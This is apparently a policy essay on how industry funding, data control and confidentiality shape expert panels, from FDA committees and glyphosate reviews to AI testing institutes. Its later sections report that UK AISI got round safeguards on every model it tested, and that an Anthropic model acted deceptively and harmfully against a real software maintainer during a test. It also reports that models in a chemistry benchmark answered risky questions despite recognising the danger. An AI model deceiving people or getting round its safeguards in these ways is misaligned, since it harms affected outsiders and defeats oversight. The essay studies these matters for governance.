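All of these studies also start from questions that the FDA had already chosen. The agency decides which drugs go to a committee, and the share of new drugs sent to one before approval fell from more than half in 2010 to 6 per cent by 2021. The agency also writes the voting questions. Daval and colleagues found that the wording varied a good deal, with some committees voting on whether approval should "be delayed" until trial results arrived. Even if every member were impartial, a question could be framed in a way that suits the sponsor, and comparing members' votes would not reveal this.

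Advisory committee votes are also becoming scarce. The FDA held only seven advisory committee meetings in 2025, according to the National Center for Health Research's *FDA Went Against Adcomm Votes More, Held Fewer Meetings in 2025*. American Action Forum's *Federal Advisory Committees Health Expertise at Risk Public Trust in Decline* reported that FDA leaders said that year they wanted to "get away" from having outside experts vote on individual drugs. Commissioner Marty Makary instead convened "expert panels" on some subjects, and FDA officials say these panels are not subject to FACA.

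### How far this applies to AI panels

AI panels usually produce an agreed text about a whole technology and seldom vote on one company's product, so there is no sponsor to favour and no record of how each member judged. We therefore cannot use the odds ratios from drug committees to estimate how much giving a technology executive a seat would change a report on AI risks.

The FDA comparison may understate how much industry ties would affect a panel on AI. An expert who advises two rival drug companies has little reason to prefer one company's drug, and Pham-Kanter found no clear bias among such people. But if a panel is considering tougher controls on all AI developers, each tie a member has to a developer is a reason to oppose the controls. The FDA studies also mostly concern professors with consulting contracts. Members of the President's Council include the chief executives of Meta and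 Nvidia, whose ties to industry are much closer.

The argument about expertise does apply to AI panels. The FDA's experience after 2007 suggests that a panel without people from the AI industry might be less expert and no more sceptical. The authority convening the panel could test this by having members score each risk separately, as in the invented ranking of risks A, B and C, and publishing the scores beside each member's financial interests.

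## Who pays

Readers need to know who pays for a panel, even when it publishes every member's financial interests. Funders shape an agenda most directly when they pick the projects. A funder who leaves that choice to others can still threaten to stop paying, and staff may then avoid subjects that would provoke the funder. A small budget can narrow an agenda even if funders neither pick projects nor make threats, because a body that cannot afford its own data, computers or specialists can study only subjects for which others will supply them free.

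Even if an independent committee chooses the projects, the funder still decides whether to keep paying and whether to increase the budget.

### The Health Effects Institute

The founders of the Health Effects Institute in Boston tried to keep funders out of project selection and to avoid depending on a single funder. In 1978 and 1979, the head of the EPA and motor industry chief executives looked for a better way to produce research that both sides could trust, and they launched the institute in 1980. The EPA and the makers of vehicles and engines typically pay equal shares, according to the institute's *HEI Sponsors*.

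GAO's 1986 review *Air Quality Standards* found that the agency got two dollars' worth of research for each federal dollar. Agency and industry officials both called the work credible and objective. Praise from funders is usually weak evidence of independence, but it is stronger here because the two funders often want different answers.

The EPA's administrator and the main industry sponsors have to agree on the board of the Health Effects Institute. The board then appoints two scientific committees without asking the sponsors, according to the institute's slides. The research committee invites proposals, picks the best and oversees the work. The review committee examines the finished study and writes a commentary on its strengths and weaknesses. The institute publishes the commentary with the results, whatever they are. The separation matters because people who chose a study and spent money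 on it have a reason to defend it. In 2025 all 20 members of the two committees worked at universities, according to the list in the institute's annual report.

Sponsors have more influence earlier, when the institute consults them on a five-year plan of research needs. The research committee bases its calls for proposals on that plan. It expects to issue about one call a year, each leading to four to eight studies, according to a federal grant record on HigherGov, a website that tracks government awards. A carmaker can argue for or against a subject but cannot choose the researchers or edit their findings. If both sponsors wanted to avoid a subject, the plan might leave it out, and the research committee would have little reason to fund it.

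### The Six Cities reanalysis

The institute's best-known project arose from a dispute over other researchers' work. In 1993 Douglas Dockery and colleagues at Harvard reported on 8,111 adults followed for 14 to 16 years in six American cities. Death rates were 26 per cent higher in the most polluted city than in the least polluted. The researchers linked the difference to fine particles, those less than 2.5 micrometres across. A much larger study using American Cancer Society data found a similar pattern in 1995, and in 1997 the EPA relied partly on both studies to set its first national limits on fine particles.

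Industry representatives, members of Congress and some scientists wanted outsiders to be able to check the data. Critics suspected that the researchers had not properly accounted for smoking or lack of exercise, and that a few years of pollution measurements could not represent decades of exposure. Some also argued that the public was entitled to any federally funded data. But the researchers had promised participants confidentiality. According to the Health Effects Institute's *Reanalysis of the Harvard Six Cities Study and the American Cancer Society* (2000), the EPA pressed Harvard and the Cancer Society to open their data, and a Harvard dean asked the institute in April 1997 to organise an independent reanalysis. The Cancer Society later made the same request.

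The institute's board appointed nine experts to oversee the work and excluded anyone who had taken part in the original studies. Two of the nine, Suresh Moolgavkar and Sverre Vedal, had published doubts about the evidence. Thirteen teams applied to do the reanalysis. The experts checked whether the leading applicants had done research to support one side in the dispute over the limits, had worked closely with the original researchers or had helped to write the EPA's scientific review. They chose a mainly Canadian team led by Daniel Krewski of the University of Ottawa.

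A written agreement gave Krewski's team access to the confidential records but left ownership with the original researchers. The team audited a sample of the records, repeated the original calculations and then tried other statistical methods. The table compares the repeated calculations with the originals. A relative risk of 1.26 means the death rate in the most polluted city was 1.26 times the rate in the least polluted one.

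| Study | Adults followed | Gap in fine particles between most and least polluted cities | Original relative risk | Reanalysed relative risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harvard Six Cities | 8,111 | 18.6 micrograms per cubic metre | 1.26 | 1.28 |
| American Cancer Society | 552,138 | 24.5 micrograms per cubic metre | 1.17 | 1.18 |

The auditors found a few coding errors, but correcting them barely changed the results. Most of the alternative methods also made little difference, though some weakened the link. In the Cancer Society data, it shrank when the team allowed for sulphur dioxide, another pollutant, or for similarities between neighbouring cities. In the Six Cities data, it fell substantially but remained statistically significant when the team accounted for the decline in particles during the study. The institute's reviewers also cautioned that no single study of this kind can establish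 that pollution causes deaths. The findings gave some support to critics' view that the picture was complicated, but not to the charge that the original results were unsound.

The institute had published a finding that industry, which provided half its funding, had reason to dislike. A finding against the studies would have embarrassed the EPA, which provided the other half, so the institute could not have pleased both. This is probably the main advantage of equal funding from opponents. Equal funding works less well when both funders would like to avoid a subject. We can't tell from the Six Cities case how the institute would treat such a subject, because industry, Congress and the EPA all wanted the reanalysis.

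Carmakers also had less at stake than industry as a whole, since vehicles are only one source of fine particles. The institute's 2010 review of research on traffic pollution was a better test. It reported strong evidence that such pollution makes children's asthma worse. The institute's sponsors still included 19 makers of vehicles and engines in 2025, when it published a study that found national limits on exhaust had probably reduced harm to newborns.

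### The public half of the budget

The EPA gave the Health Effects Institute $25 million for 2015 to 2020, according to the agency's *Partnership with the Health Effects Institute* (2019). In September 2025 it awarded the institute $15 million for the next five years, according to HigherGov. That is $3 million a year, down from about $5 million, before adjusting for inflation.

If manufacturers also cut their payments to $3 million a year, the institute could afford fewer studies. If they paid $5 million, they would supply five-eighths of the money from the two main sponsors, and the institute would fear a threat to leave from them more than one from the government. A cut in public funding can therefore increase industry's influence even if no company asks for it.

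The Trump administration made the award while it was reconsidering the national limit on fine particles, so it evidently did not regard the institute as an enemy. The grant record lists the award under clean air, "American energy dominance" and "American auto jobs". The agency uses these headings for its spending in general, and they may have no effect on the studies.

The agency committed the full $15 million at the start, and the grant runs until August 2030. The next award looks less certain because in June 2026 the House Appropriations Committee (2026) proposed cutting the agency's budget for the 2027 fiscal year by $1.78 billion, or 20 per cent. An agency that has to save that much may find an outside research grant easier to cut than its own staff, although the committee did not target the institute.

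### Tobacco's scientific board

Funders can steer research despite a scientific board if they keep some of the choices for themselves. In 1988 Philip Morris, R. J. Reynolds and Lorillard founded the Center for Indoor Air Research, whose stated aim was to sponsor objective research on indoor air, including tobacco smoke. Evidence that second-hand smoke harmed non-smokers threatened cigarette sales because it was leading governments to restrict smoking in public. The center was not a joint body, since it had no public partner, but it had a Science Advisory Board, as joint bodies often do.

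Bero's *Tobacco industry manipulation of research* describes two sets of grants that the center ran. From 1989 to 1993 it spent $11.2 million on projects that its scientific board had reviewed, and another $4 million on "special-reviewed" projects, which tobacco executives on its board of directors chose themselves. This gave researchers an unusual chance to compare how scientists and executives spend money from the same companies.

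Barnes and Bero's *Industry-funded research and conflict of interest* (1996) compared the executives' projects with the peer-reviewed ones. Almost two-thirds of the executives' projects dealt with second-hand smoke, while 70 per cent of the peer-reviewed projects dealt with other indoor pollutants. The executives' projects were also more likely to support the industry's position, and the industry was more likely to use them to argue against limits on smoking in public places.

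Most of the executives' projects measured how much smoke people encountered rather than whether it made them ill. An accurate measurement of the smoke in a well-ventilated office could still give policymakers little idea of whether that amount was dangerous, but the companies could cite it to claim that people breathed in too little smoke to be seriously harmed. The companies could therefore benefit from choosing the question even if nobody falsified the results. In one case, though, a congressional subcommittee found that someone had altered and fabricated data in a study funded by the center, which concluded that good ventilation could keep air clean despite moderate smoking.

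Barnes and Bero suspected that the companies funded the peer-reviewed projects to gain credibility and to divert attention from smoke. That motive is hard to establish from a list of grants, because other indoor pollutants can be real hazards and independent scientists may have thought them worth studying. But in 1992 the center removed tobacco smoke from its mission statement, and its research then moved away from the health effects of second-hand smoke. Scientists on the board could pick good proposals only within the field the companies had chosen.

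The Health Effects Institute's sponsors also influence its field of research, but their interests differ and they have no separate fund for projects they favour. The tobacco center closed under the 1998 settlement between the cigarette makers and 46 American states. Two years later Philip Morris started a similarly structured research programme, and three of its six scientific advisers had earlier ties to the center.

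### Company money for AI safety research

The British government has also invited companies to help pay for research on the risks of their own products. In 2025 UK AISI launched the Alignment Project, a fund for research on making AI systems act as people intend. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, about a fifth of the more than £27 million total, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* (2026). Microsoft, Anthropic and Amazon's cloud business also back the fund, along with charities, investors and public bodies from Britain, Canada and Australia.

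OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* states that the company's money did not influence how the fund chose projects. The timing of the grant supports this for the first round, since OpenAI described its money as paying for more proposals from a pool that experts had already vetted. The fund received more than 800 applications. Staff at the UK AI Security Institute shortlisted 101 and helped those applicants improve their plans. Expert reviewers and a moderation board then assessed the full proposals, and 60 won grants.

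The companies might still influence later rounds if officials feared losing them as backers. In February 2026 the government said that a second round would open that summer. The fund's website, the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project*, now says that a similar programme is unlikely in 2026, though the institute expects to offer other academic grants. The notice gives no reason for the change, and nothing suggests that a company caused it. There has therefore been no second round in which to see whether officials would fund work that a backer disliked.

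The fund's subject was also set before anyone applied. It pays for work on how to stop AI systems from taking actions that threaten collective security, and on how to design systems that would not attempt them, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas*. Both questions are important, and companies have good reasons to want answers. But a proposal to study AI's effect on wages or its use by police would probably fall outside the scope. Officials may have chosen this scope because UK AISI works on security, so the choice does not show that the companies insisted on it.

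The UK AI Security Institute says seven outside experts guide the fund's direction. Six come from universities and research organisations, and one, Sydney Levine, comes from Google DeepMind. Google is not among the listed backers, so a developer can help guide the fund without paying into it.

Companies have a more central role in the AI Safety Fund of the Frontier Model Forum, a trade group that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up in 2023. That October, the four companies and several philanthropists promised the fund more than $10 million. The Meridian Institute, an American non-profit, ran the grants at first, with advice from a committee that included independent experts and people from AI companies. An outside administrator can keep sponsors from choosing who gets grants. But the fund has no government partner whose interests differ from the companies', as the EPA's do from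 the carmakers', so the philanthropists would have to balance the companies' influence.

### The testers' budgets

CAISI and UK AISI test models with public money, so no company picks their projects by paying for them. A shortage of money is more likely to be a problem, especially for CAISI, the American body. ABC News reported that UK AISI's budget was eight times CAISI's, and official figures roughly agree. Congress allowed up to $10 million for CAISI in 2024. UK AISI put its own funding at £66 million a year in 2025, or about $88 million at the exchange rate OpenAI used for its grant. That is closer to nine times as much, though the figures come from different years and CAISI also gets help from evaluators at other agencies.

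OpenAI gave the British fund $7.5 million in a single gift, three-quarters of what CAISSI receives in a year. UK AISI has recruited more than 100 technical staff, including senior people who used to work at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. A centre with $10 million a year would struggle to hire as many at the salaries they can command, let alone pay for the computing power to design and run its own tests. That makes it more likely to test for the risks developers have already studied, using the models and tests they supply.

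By August 2026 OpenAI had asked policymakers to give CAISSI more money and support. The company may want better scrutiny of AI, including its own. A centre with a bigger budget could build tests that developers had not thought of, and would depend less on their help. Asking for this funding would also be an odd way to capture the agency, since Congress would control the money.

A more suspicious reading is that OpenAI wants to strengthen a tester that cannot punish it. Companies could point to a well-funded voluntary centre as a reason not to create a regulator, and a favourable government test could reassure customers. OpenAI may well have both motives. Its position on proposals against its interests, such as letting the centre publish unfavourable results without a developer's consent, could be better evidence. Whatever OpenAI's motives, extra public money would make the centre less dependent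 on companies, as long as Congress attached no conditions that favoured them.

### When members pay

Public funding can also affect who takes part in a body. The Multi-State ISAC collects and shares reports of cyberattacks among American state, local, tribal and territorial governments. For years the federal government paid much of the cost and members joined for free. That funding ended in September 2025, and the non-profit Center for Internet Security, which runs the ISAC, began charging for membership.

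An information-sharing centre learns about attacks partly from its members, so charging them a fee can change which threats it sees. Suppose 1,000 small towns and 100 large authorities belong to such a centre. Each town reports one extortion attack a year, and each large authority reports five intrusions by foreign spies. The centre receives 1,000 reports of extortion and 500 of spying, so its staff put extortion first. If 700 towns then leave because they cannot afford the fee, the centre receives 300 reports of extortion and 500 of spying. Spying moves to the top of the list, although criminals are attacking as many towns as before.

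The numbers are invented, and analysts who knew which members had left could correct for the missing reports. A centre funded by members' fees also has less to fear from a federal official who dislikes its warnings. But the members who pay most will probably expect the most attention, and a town that has left cannot complain at meetings that the centre is neglecting its problems.

Technology companies can fill some of the gap. In September 2026 the Center for Internet Security (2026) announced a pilot with OpenAI in which state and local bodies will use the company's technology to find security weaknesses and decide which to fix first. Sasha Baker, OpenAI's head of national security policy, said the partnership should reach "smaller and under-resourced teams", which may include some that cannot afford much else. The center will use the results to write guidance on adopting AI for cybersecurity.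 The pilot is therefore about how AI can help defenders, a question that suits a company selling AI. A town that wanted to know whether the same effort spent on staff training or better backups would improve its security more would need to find funding for a different study.

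## Who holds the evidence

Even a town that found the money for its own study would need data, and companies hold much of the evidence about their own products. This lets them influence a ranking without a seat or a vote. If a body cannot measure a risk, its members may drop it, as the staff dropped risk B in the invented ranking, or give it a low score because nobody has shown them any harm. Such a low score is harder to notice than an omission, because readers will assume that someone measured the risk.

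A company decides which tests to run. It can also withhold data, or give officials the results on terms that stop anyone else from checking them. The dispute over glyphosate, the weedkiller in Monsanto's Roundup, is unusually well documented because lawsuits have since made many of the papers public.

### Two verdicts on glyphosate

In March 2015 the World Health Organization's International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC) classified glyphosate as "probably carcinogenic to humans". Later that year the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) concluded that glyphosate was unlikely to pose a carcinogenic hazard, and in 2016 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) reached a similar conclusion. None of the three is a joint body, but EFSA and the EPA depend on manufacturers for much of their toxicology data, as AI testers depend on developers for access to models.

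A common explanation is that the agencies asked different questions. A hazard is something that can cause harm under some circumstances, while a risk is the harm to expect from a particular exposure. IARC looks for hazards "even when risks are very low at current exposure levels", according to a passage quoted by Bayer, which bought Monsanto in 2018. In *Who's Afraid of Roundup?*, Kabat (2019) complains that IARC therefore counts evidence even when it is irrelevant to the amounts people are exposed to.

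This explains the EPA's answer better than EFSA's. The EPA limited its conclusion to doses "relevant for human health risk assessment", which in practice meant residues in food. But EFSA answered the hazard question first, using definitions of strong and weak evidence much like IARC's, according to *Glyphosate toxicity and carcinogenicity* by Tarazona, Court-Marques and colleagues (2017). They worked for EFSA and for the German institute that took part in the assessment, so they were defending their own work, but they described the differences in detail.

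| | IARC | EFSA |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Hazard only | Hazard, then the risk from approved uses |
| Substance | Glyphosate and the products containing it, taken together | Glyphosate itself, with each product assessed separately |
| Animal cancer studies | Six company studies, known from published summaries, and one published study | Five further company studies, with access to the original reports |
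| Evidence of DNA damage | Mostly published studies of people, other mammals, fish, plants and cells | Company and published studies, with the focus on mammals and cells |
| Studies of people | Limited evidence of a link to non-Hodgkin lymphoma, a blood cancer | The same studies, judged too weak to classify glyphosate as a carcinogen |

Only one team had published an animal cancer study of pure glyphosate, so even IARC relied mainly on companies' experiments. IARC does not use unpublished reports, so it read about these experiments in summaries that the EPA issued in 1993 and an international panel issued in 2004. The five studies it missed might seem to explain why EFSA was less worried.

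They explain only part of it. The three extra rat studies showed no relevant increase in tumours, but in both extra mouse studies tumours became more common as the dose rose. In one, from 2009, malignant lymphoma appeared in none of 51 untreated males, then in one, two and five of 51 at successively higher doses. The p-value is the chance of a result at least this extreme if glyphosate had no effect, and researchers usually want it below 0.05. Comparing the top-dose group with the untreated group gives 0.056, while a standard test for a trend across all four groups gives less than 0.01.

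EFSA's reviewers discounted the trend. They pointed out that this lymphoma is common in that strain of mouse, that the direct comparison was not significant, and that mice in other studies had received similar doses without a consistent increase. In a 1997 study, for example, two of 50 untreated males had the disease, while none of the 50 males given slightly more than the highest 2009 dose did. But participants in a 2021 workshop objected, in *Conducting evaluations of evidence that are transparent* (2022), that the EPA's own guidelines treat a significant result in either a trend test or a direct comparison as enough to rule out chance. They thought the agencies were divided more by how they read the animal evidence than by the distinction between hazard and risk.

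IARC might therefore have found some support for its view in the studies it could not see. Secrecy probably affected who could challenge EFSA's answer more than it affected the answer itself, since an outside statistician needs the tumour counts to run a trend test.

### Benbrook's count

The agencies' evidence differed more on whether glyphosate damages DNA, one way a chemical can cause cancer. In *How did the US EPA and IARC reach diametrically opposed conclusions*, Benbrook (2019) counted the tests in the main tables of the EPA's 2016 evaluation and IARC's report. He called a test positive if it found a significant effect at any dose and at least one agency accepted the result. Benbrook has served as an expert witness for people suing Monsanto.

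| Substance tested | Company tests | Positive | Published tests | Positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure glyphosate | 52 | 1 | 52 | 35 |
| Products containing glyphosate | 43 | 0 | 65 | 49 |
| AMPA, which forms when glyphosate breaks down | 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| All | 95 | 1 (1%) | 122 | 89 (73%) |

Part of the gap comes from the choice of test. Companies used 51 of their 95 tests to check for mutations in bacteria, and all 51 were negative. The EPA requires only one such test for an active ingredient. Some of the repetition arose because several manufacturers sold glyphosate and had to submit their own data, but Benbrook notes that these tests are cheap and that by then everyone expected them to be negative. Companies ran only two tests that looked directly for DNA damage, while other researchers published 68, of which 59 were positive.

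The gap between company and published tests remains when they use the same method. One common test looks for stray chromosome fragments in the cells of treated mammals. The result was positive in one of 29 company tests and nine of 19 published ones, excluding tests of AMPA.

There are reasons to doubt both sets of results. If glyphosate were harmless and each test had a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, 95 tests should produce about five positives rather than one. Benbrook says that the people who write up company studies often set aside a positive result because the dose was excessive or killed the cells for some other reason. That can be good science, but he could not find out how regulators check these decisions. University researchers may be slower to publish a test that finds nothing, and counting an effect at any dose as a positive will include some flukes. Counting tests also gives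 a poor experiment the same weight as a good one.

The EPA cited 51 of the 118 tests in IARC's main tables. Of those, 24 concerned commercial products, and the agency gave them little weight. Four reviews commissioned by Monsanto cited more of the tests than the EPA did, 84 of the 118.

EPA staff had defended their approach before Benbrook's paper came out. Perron and Bloem (2018), in *Glyphosate*, wrote that the agency had used 15 animal cancer studies to IARC's eight (by their count), and that its process was more transparent because outside experts had reviewed its draft at a public meeting. IARC's experts deliberate in private. Company laboratories also follow official test guidelines, agency inspectors visit them periodically, and EPA scientists write their own evaluation of each report. But the same memo explains that company studies are proprietary and that the agency cannot post them.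 Anyone who wants one must file a freedom-of-information request and sign a form declaring that they don't work for a pesticide producer.

The agency's direct reply to Benbrook was brief. Perron (2020), in *Glyphosate*, listed his paper among 65 that the public had sent in. She wrote that one study from his tables was worth re-examining, and none of the 65 papers changed the agency's assessment.

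Manufacturers also hold the recipes for their glyphosate products. Farmers spray glyphosate mixed with other ingredients, some of which help it get into cells. As Tarazona and colleagues acknowledge, companies do not disclose the full composition, so researchers cannot attribute an effect to a particular ingredient. Perron gave many studies of products little weight, partly because the agency could not determine from a name such as Roundup which formulation the researchers had used. The researchers could have recorded the exact product and measured the dose. The manufacturers had the full recipes, but according to Benbrook, they used pure glyphosate in all of their long-term animal studies.

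### Courts, a new law and a retraction

Four members of the European Parliament asked EFSA for the unpublished cancer studies on glyphosate, and EFSA withheld the parts that described the methods and discussed the results. In March 2019 the EU's General Court annulled that refusal. It reasoned that farmers release glyphosate into the environment, and that under EU law the public interest in information about such emissions overrides a company's commercial interests. On the same day it ruled for Anthony Tweedale, a campaigner who had asked for two other glyphosate studies.

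Under an EU law that took effect in March 2021, EFSA now routinely publishes the studies that companies submit, except for details it agrees to keep confidential. Companies must also notify EFSA when they commission a study, so officials can ask about any that never arrive. The notification rule may matter more in the long run, because publishing submitted studies does not reveal the results a company withholds.

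Disclosure can also reveal who wrote a paper. In 2000 Gary Williams, Robert Kroes and Ian Munro published a review concluding that Roundup posed no health risk to humans. Other papers cited it 614 times. In 2017 a lawsuit revealed emails in which a Monsanto employee suggested that the company write a new paper and have outside scientists "edit & sign their names so to speak". The employee added that the company had handled the 2000 review this way.

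The journal retracted the review only in November 2025, after two academics, Alexander Kaurov and Naomi Oreskes, formally asked it to, according to Retraction Watch's *Glyphosate safety article retracted eight years after Monsanto ghostwriting revealed in court* (2025). The editor, Martin van den Berg, said no one had complained to him before. In his retraction notice, he also raised the possibility that the scientists had received undisclosed payments from Monsanto (Nestle 2026). He objected that they had based their conclusions about cancer solely on unpublished Monsanto studies and ignored other studies, according to The New Lede's *Citing "serious ethical concerns," journal retracts key Monsanto Roundup safety study* (2025).

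Bayer replied that the review's acknowledgements thanked Monsanto's scientists for their help. In July 2026 a large group of toxicologists, some of them from chemical companies and consultancies, called on the journal to reverse the retraction. In *Retraction of the landmark glyphosate safety publication by Williams, Kroes and Munro*, Borgert, Abdollahi and colleagues argue that nobody has found a scientific flaw in the review and that later assessments with fuller data reached similar conclusions.

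Ghostwriting does not make a conclusion false, and EFSA had read the original studies itself. But a panel that treats a company's ghostwritten review as independent support for that company's studies counts the company's opinion twice. The EPA has a similar problem with a 2013 paper. The agency knew for nearly a decade that Monsanto had ghostwritten it and kept relying on it without telling the public, according to SEJ's *EPA Relied on Roundup Study After Learning Monsanto Was a "Ghost Writer"* (2026), which summarises a Mother Jones investigation.

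The scientific argument over glyphosate's safety continues. Gillam (2026) reported in *EPA and HHS Teaming Up on Expanded Review of Glyphosate Weedkiller Safety* that American officials said in September 2026 they were expanding their review of the chemical. In November a federal health institute issued three documents on glyphosate, but Health Nerd (2026), in *Glyphosate Still Probably Doesn't Cause Cancer*, found no new data in them.

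### What developers have agreed to show

EFSA has leverage over pesticide manufacturers because they cannot get a product approved without supplying the required studies. CAISI lacks this leverage because AI developers do not need its approval to release a model. Unless a law compels access, the centre can examine only what developers agree to share.

The US AI Safety Institute announced its first agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024. They covered joint safety assessments and research on reducing risks, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*. The Trump administration later renegotiated both. NIST says the new terms reflect directives from the commerce secretary and the administration's AI Action Plan. In Axios's *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, a spokesperson said the partnerships were "ongoing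 and reflect updated MOUs" (memorandums of understanding). Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI were added in May 2026, so five developers now have agreements.

Officials have described these agreements without publishing their full terms, so the public knows only part of the bargain.

| Subject | What officials have made public | What remains undisclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Testing before and after release | Whether a company must submit every major model |
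| Safeguards | Developers frequently supply versions with safeguards reduced or removed | Which developers do so, and whether testers can insist |
| Time | No figure | Any minimum period, and whether a release must wait for the results |
| Classified testing | The agreements support it | The subjects and the findings |
| Work done | More than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some on unreleased models | A full list of models and results, and any changes that followed |
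| Publication | No stated rule | Whether a company can veto, delay or edit a report |
| Withdrawal | The agreements are voluntary | How much notice a company must give, if any |

The count of 40 evaluations shows that the centre is busy, but not whether each developer submitted its most capable models, how deeply the testers could probe them, or whether anyone delayed a release because of the results. Ten long evaluations that began while developers could still change the model would give officials much more influence than 40 short checks of nearly finished products.

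Officials have good reasons to keep some of this secret. A detailed account of how a model helped with a weapon could be dangerous, and developers will not hand over an unreleased model if a rival can read about it. These reasons apply much less to the contract terms. The centre could publish the minimum testing time, or say whether companies can block a report, without helping anyone build a weapon.

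Testers who use a model without safeguards learn what it can do, which is the hazard. The risk to the public also depends on how well the safeguards work, how many people try to get round them and how capable those people are. Developers hold most of the information about attempted misuse. If a company responds to an alarming test result by saying that the version people use is safer, testers without its usage records will find that hard to check.

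### Britain's access and its published findings

UK AISI also depends on companies' consent. At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, leading developers agreed to let governments test their models before release. The following April, Politico reported that several had yet to give the institute that access. The government has since published memorandums of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI, but they set out broad aims and don't specify how long testers get with a model or who approves a report.

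The institute's publications have nevertheless become more revealing. In May 2024 it reported that simple tricks could defeat the safeguards of all five models it had tested, but it identified the models only by colour, so readers could not tell which companies had done badly. That November it and its American counterpart published a joint report on a named Anthropic model, whose safeguards the testers had got round in most cases using publicly available methods. The two bodies published another on an OpenAI model in December, and warned in both reports that the testers had had limited time.

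By the end of 2025, UK AISI said it had tested more than 30 models and had found ways round the safeguards of every system it examined. CAISI has published an evaluation of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, but it did not need DeepSeek's consent because anyone can download the models.

In October 2026 the British institute published *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, which describes a test that July in which an Anthropic model took harmful and deceptive actions against a real software project and its maintainer. The institute said that no harm resulted. When its staff later replayed the scenario, the model did not attack less often after being told that the target was a real, unrelated person. Anthropic, which helps to fund the institute's Alignment Project, called the behaviour "a severe form of dishonesty" in its own assessment.

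Publishing this report is evidence of the institute's independence, since it relies on Anthropic for models and some research money. The report also reflected badly on the institute, whose staff had run the test with internet access on and some safeguards off. But an incident that affects an outsider is hard to keep quiet, and Anthropic chose to discuss it openly. The institute also found that newer Anthropic models attacked less often, which the company presumably welcomed. Publication would be stronger evidence of independence if only the institute and the developer knew about a damaging result and the developer wanted it kept private.

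### Who makes the measuring tools

Even testers with full access need questions to put to a model. In February 2025 Scale AI, which builds AI tests for businesses and governments, announced a research agreement with the centre that is now CAISSI. The first product, DualChem, came out on 28 October 2026, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). It is a benchmark, or standardised test, of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. Experts compiled the questions and doctoral-level evaluators reviewed them.

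Scale tested about 30 models, which typically answered around half of the questions correctly. The best model answered about 67 per cent correctly. More worryingly, models often rated a question's potential for misuse differently from the experts, and they usually answered even when they had recognised that potential. Scale's researchers had expected models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but they did not.

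Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, said that the government chose chemistry after Scale asked where to begin. Scale helped decide what would count as a measurement of that risk. One of its aims was to learn how much a model helps a novice, but a question-and-answer test measures only what the model knows and will say.

Scale also has its own interests. It sells services to AI developers, and Meta, which makes AI models, bought 49 per cent of the company in 2025. Nothing suggests that this affected DualChem. But Scale has withheld the test data so that developers cannot train their models on the answers. This is sensible, though it makes it hard for outsiders to check whether the questions favour one developer's models or leave out an important kind of misuse.

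Fenkell told FedScoop that Scale could "easily" build more tests in any subject the government cares about. If it does, officials will have plenty of results on whatever a quiz can measure well. Glyphosate's manufacturers ran bacterial tests 51 times but looked directly for DNA damage only twice. An AI testing centre could end up with a similar imbalance, without intending to mislead, by running the tests it already has.

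### What testers cannot learn from a model

Some of the most widely discussed risks of AI depend on what people do with it over months or years. A tester can show that a model does bookkeeping well, but not whether firms will dismiss their bookkeepers, retrain them or give them more clients. A tester also can't learn from a thousand conversations with a chatbot whether a lonely teenager who talks to it every night will be better or worse off months later.

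Developers hold some of the missing evidence in their records of how people use their products. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With about 800 million weekly users, that was roughly 1.2 million people. Testing before release could not have produced this estimate. Outsiders could not have produced it afterwards either, because OpenAI had the conversations and decided what counted as a sign. The estimate does not measure whether ChatGPT made those people safer or less safe. Researchers would need to follow users over time and compare them with similar people who did not use ChatGPT to find out.

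NIST says CAISSI's agreements support "information-sharing" but doesn't say whether this includes records of use. Privacy law would limit what developers could hand over, though they could share totals or let approved researchers work on the data inside the company, much as Krewski's team worked on confidential health records in the Six Cities reanalysis. Even that would not be enough to assess effects on jobs, because employers and tax authorities hold the records of hiring, dismissals and earnings, and CAISSI's testing agreements are with AI developers.

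## What private meetings and confidential sharing do to the agenda

Companies rarely hand over records of attacks, accidents or misuse unless someone promises to keep them private. With that promise, a joint body can learn about a risk that outsiders knew nothing about. But confidentiality also prevents outsiders from seeing which other risks the members raised and then dropped.

Suppose a bank finds a weakness in its payment system. If it warns other banks, it can expect useful warnings in return, worth perhaps $50,000. But it also sees a 2 per cent chance that its report will reach a customer's lawyer and cost it $10 million, an expected loss of $200,000, so it keeps quiet. If a law cut that chance to 0.2 per cent, the expected loss would fall to $20,000 and the bank would report the weakness. These figures are invented, but the bank would reason the same way about a rival that could use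 the report to win customers, or a regulator that could use it to open a case.

The harm done by secrecy is harder to measure. Bachrach and Baratz's test for a suppressed issue requires evidence that the issue was raised, which the president's public order provided in the SolarWinds case. If a power company asks a closed committee to study a risk and the other members persuade it to drop the request, outsiders will see only the risks that the committee did study.

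### From a member's report to an alert

ISACs began with a directive that President Clinton signed in May 1998. He encouraged the owners of essential services to set up a centre that would collect reports of threats, remove sensitive details and pass the results to companies and the government. He left the design largely to the companies but suggested the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention as a partial model. Unlike that agency, which publishes counts of many illnesses, an ISAC shows most of its reports only to members.

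If the bank does report the attack, its security staff send the ISAC a description, often without the bank's name. They mark it with a colour that shows who may see it: red for named recipients only, amber for the recipients' organisations, green for the wider community and clear for anyone. The ISAC's analysts remove details that could identify the bank or its customers, compare the report with others and decide how urgent it is. They then send members an alert, often with technical details that members can use to block the attack.

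The ISAC may also pass the information to the government. A federal programme sends "indicators", technical signs of an attack such as a malicious website, directly to participants' computers. Most indicators come from government agencies, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026), so officials also influence which threats companies look for.

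| Stage | Who decides | What can drop out |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | The member's security staff | Attacks that nobody spots |
| Reporting | The member's managers and lawyers | Incidents that would embarrass the company |
| Anonymising | The ISAC's analysts | Details that show which kind of company is in danger |
| Ranking | The ISAC's analysts | Threats to a few small members |
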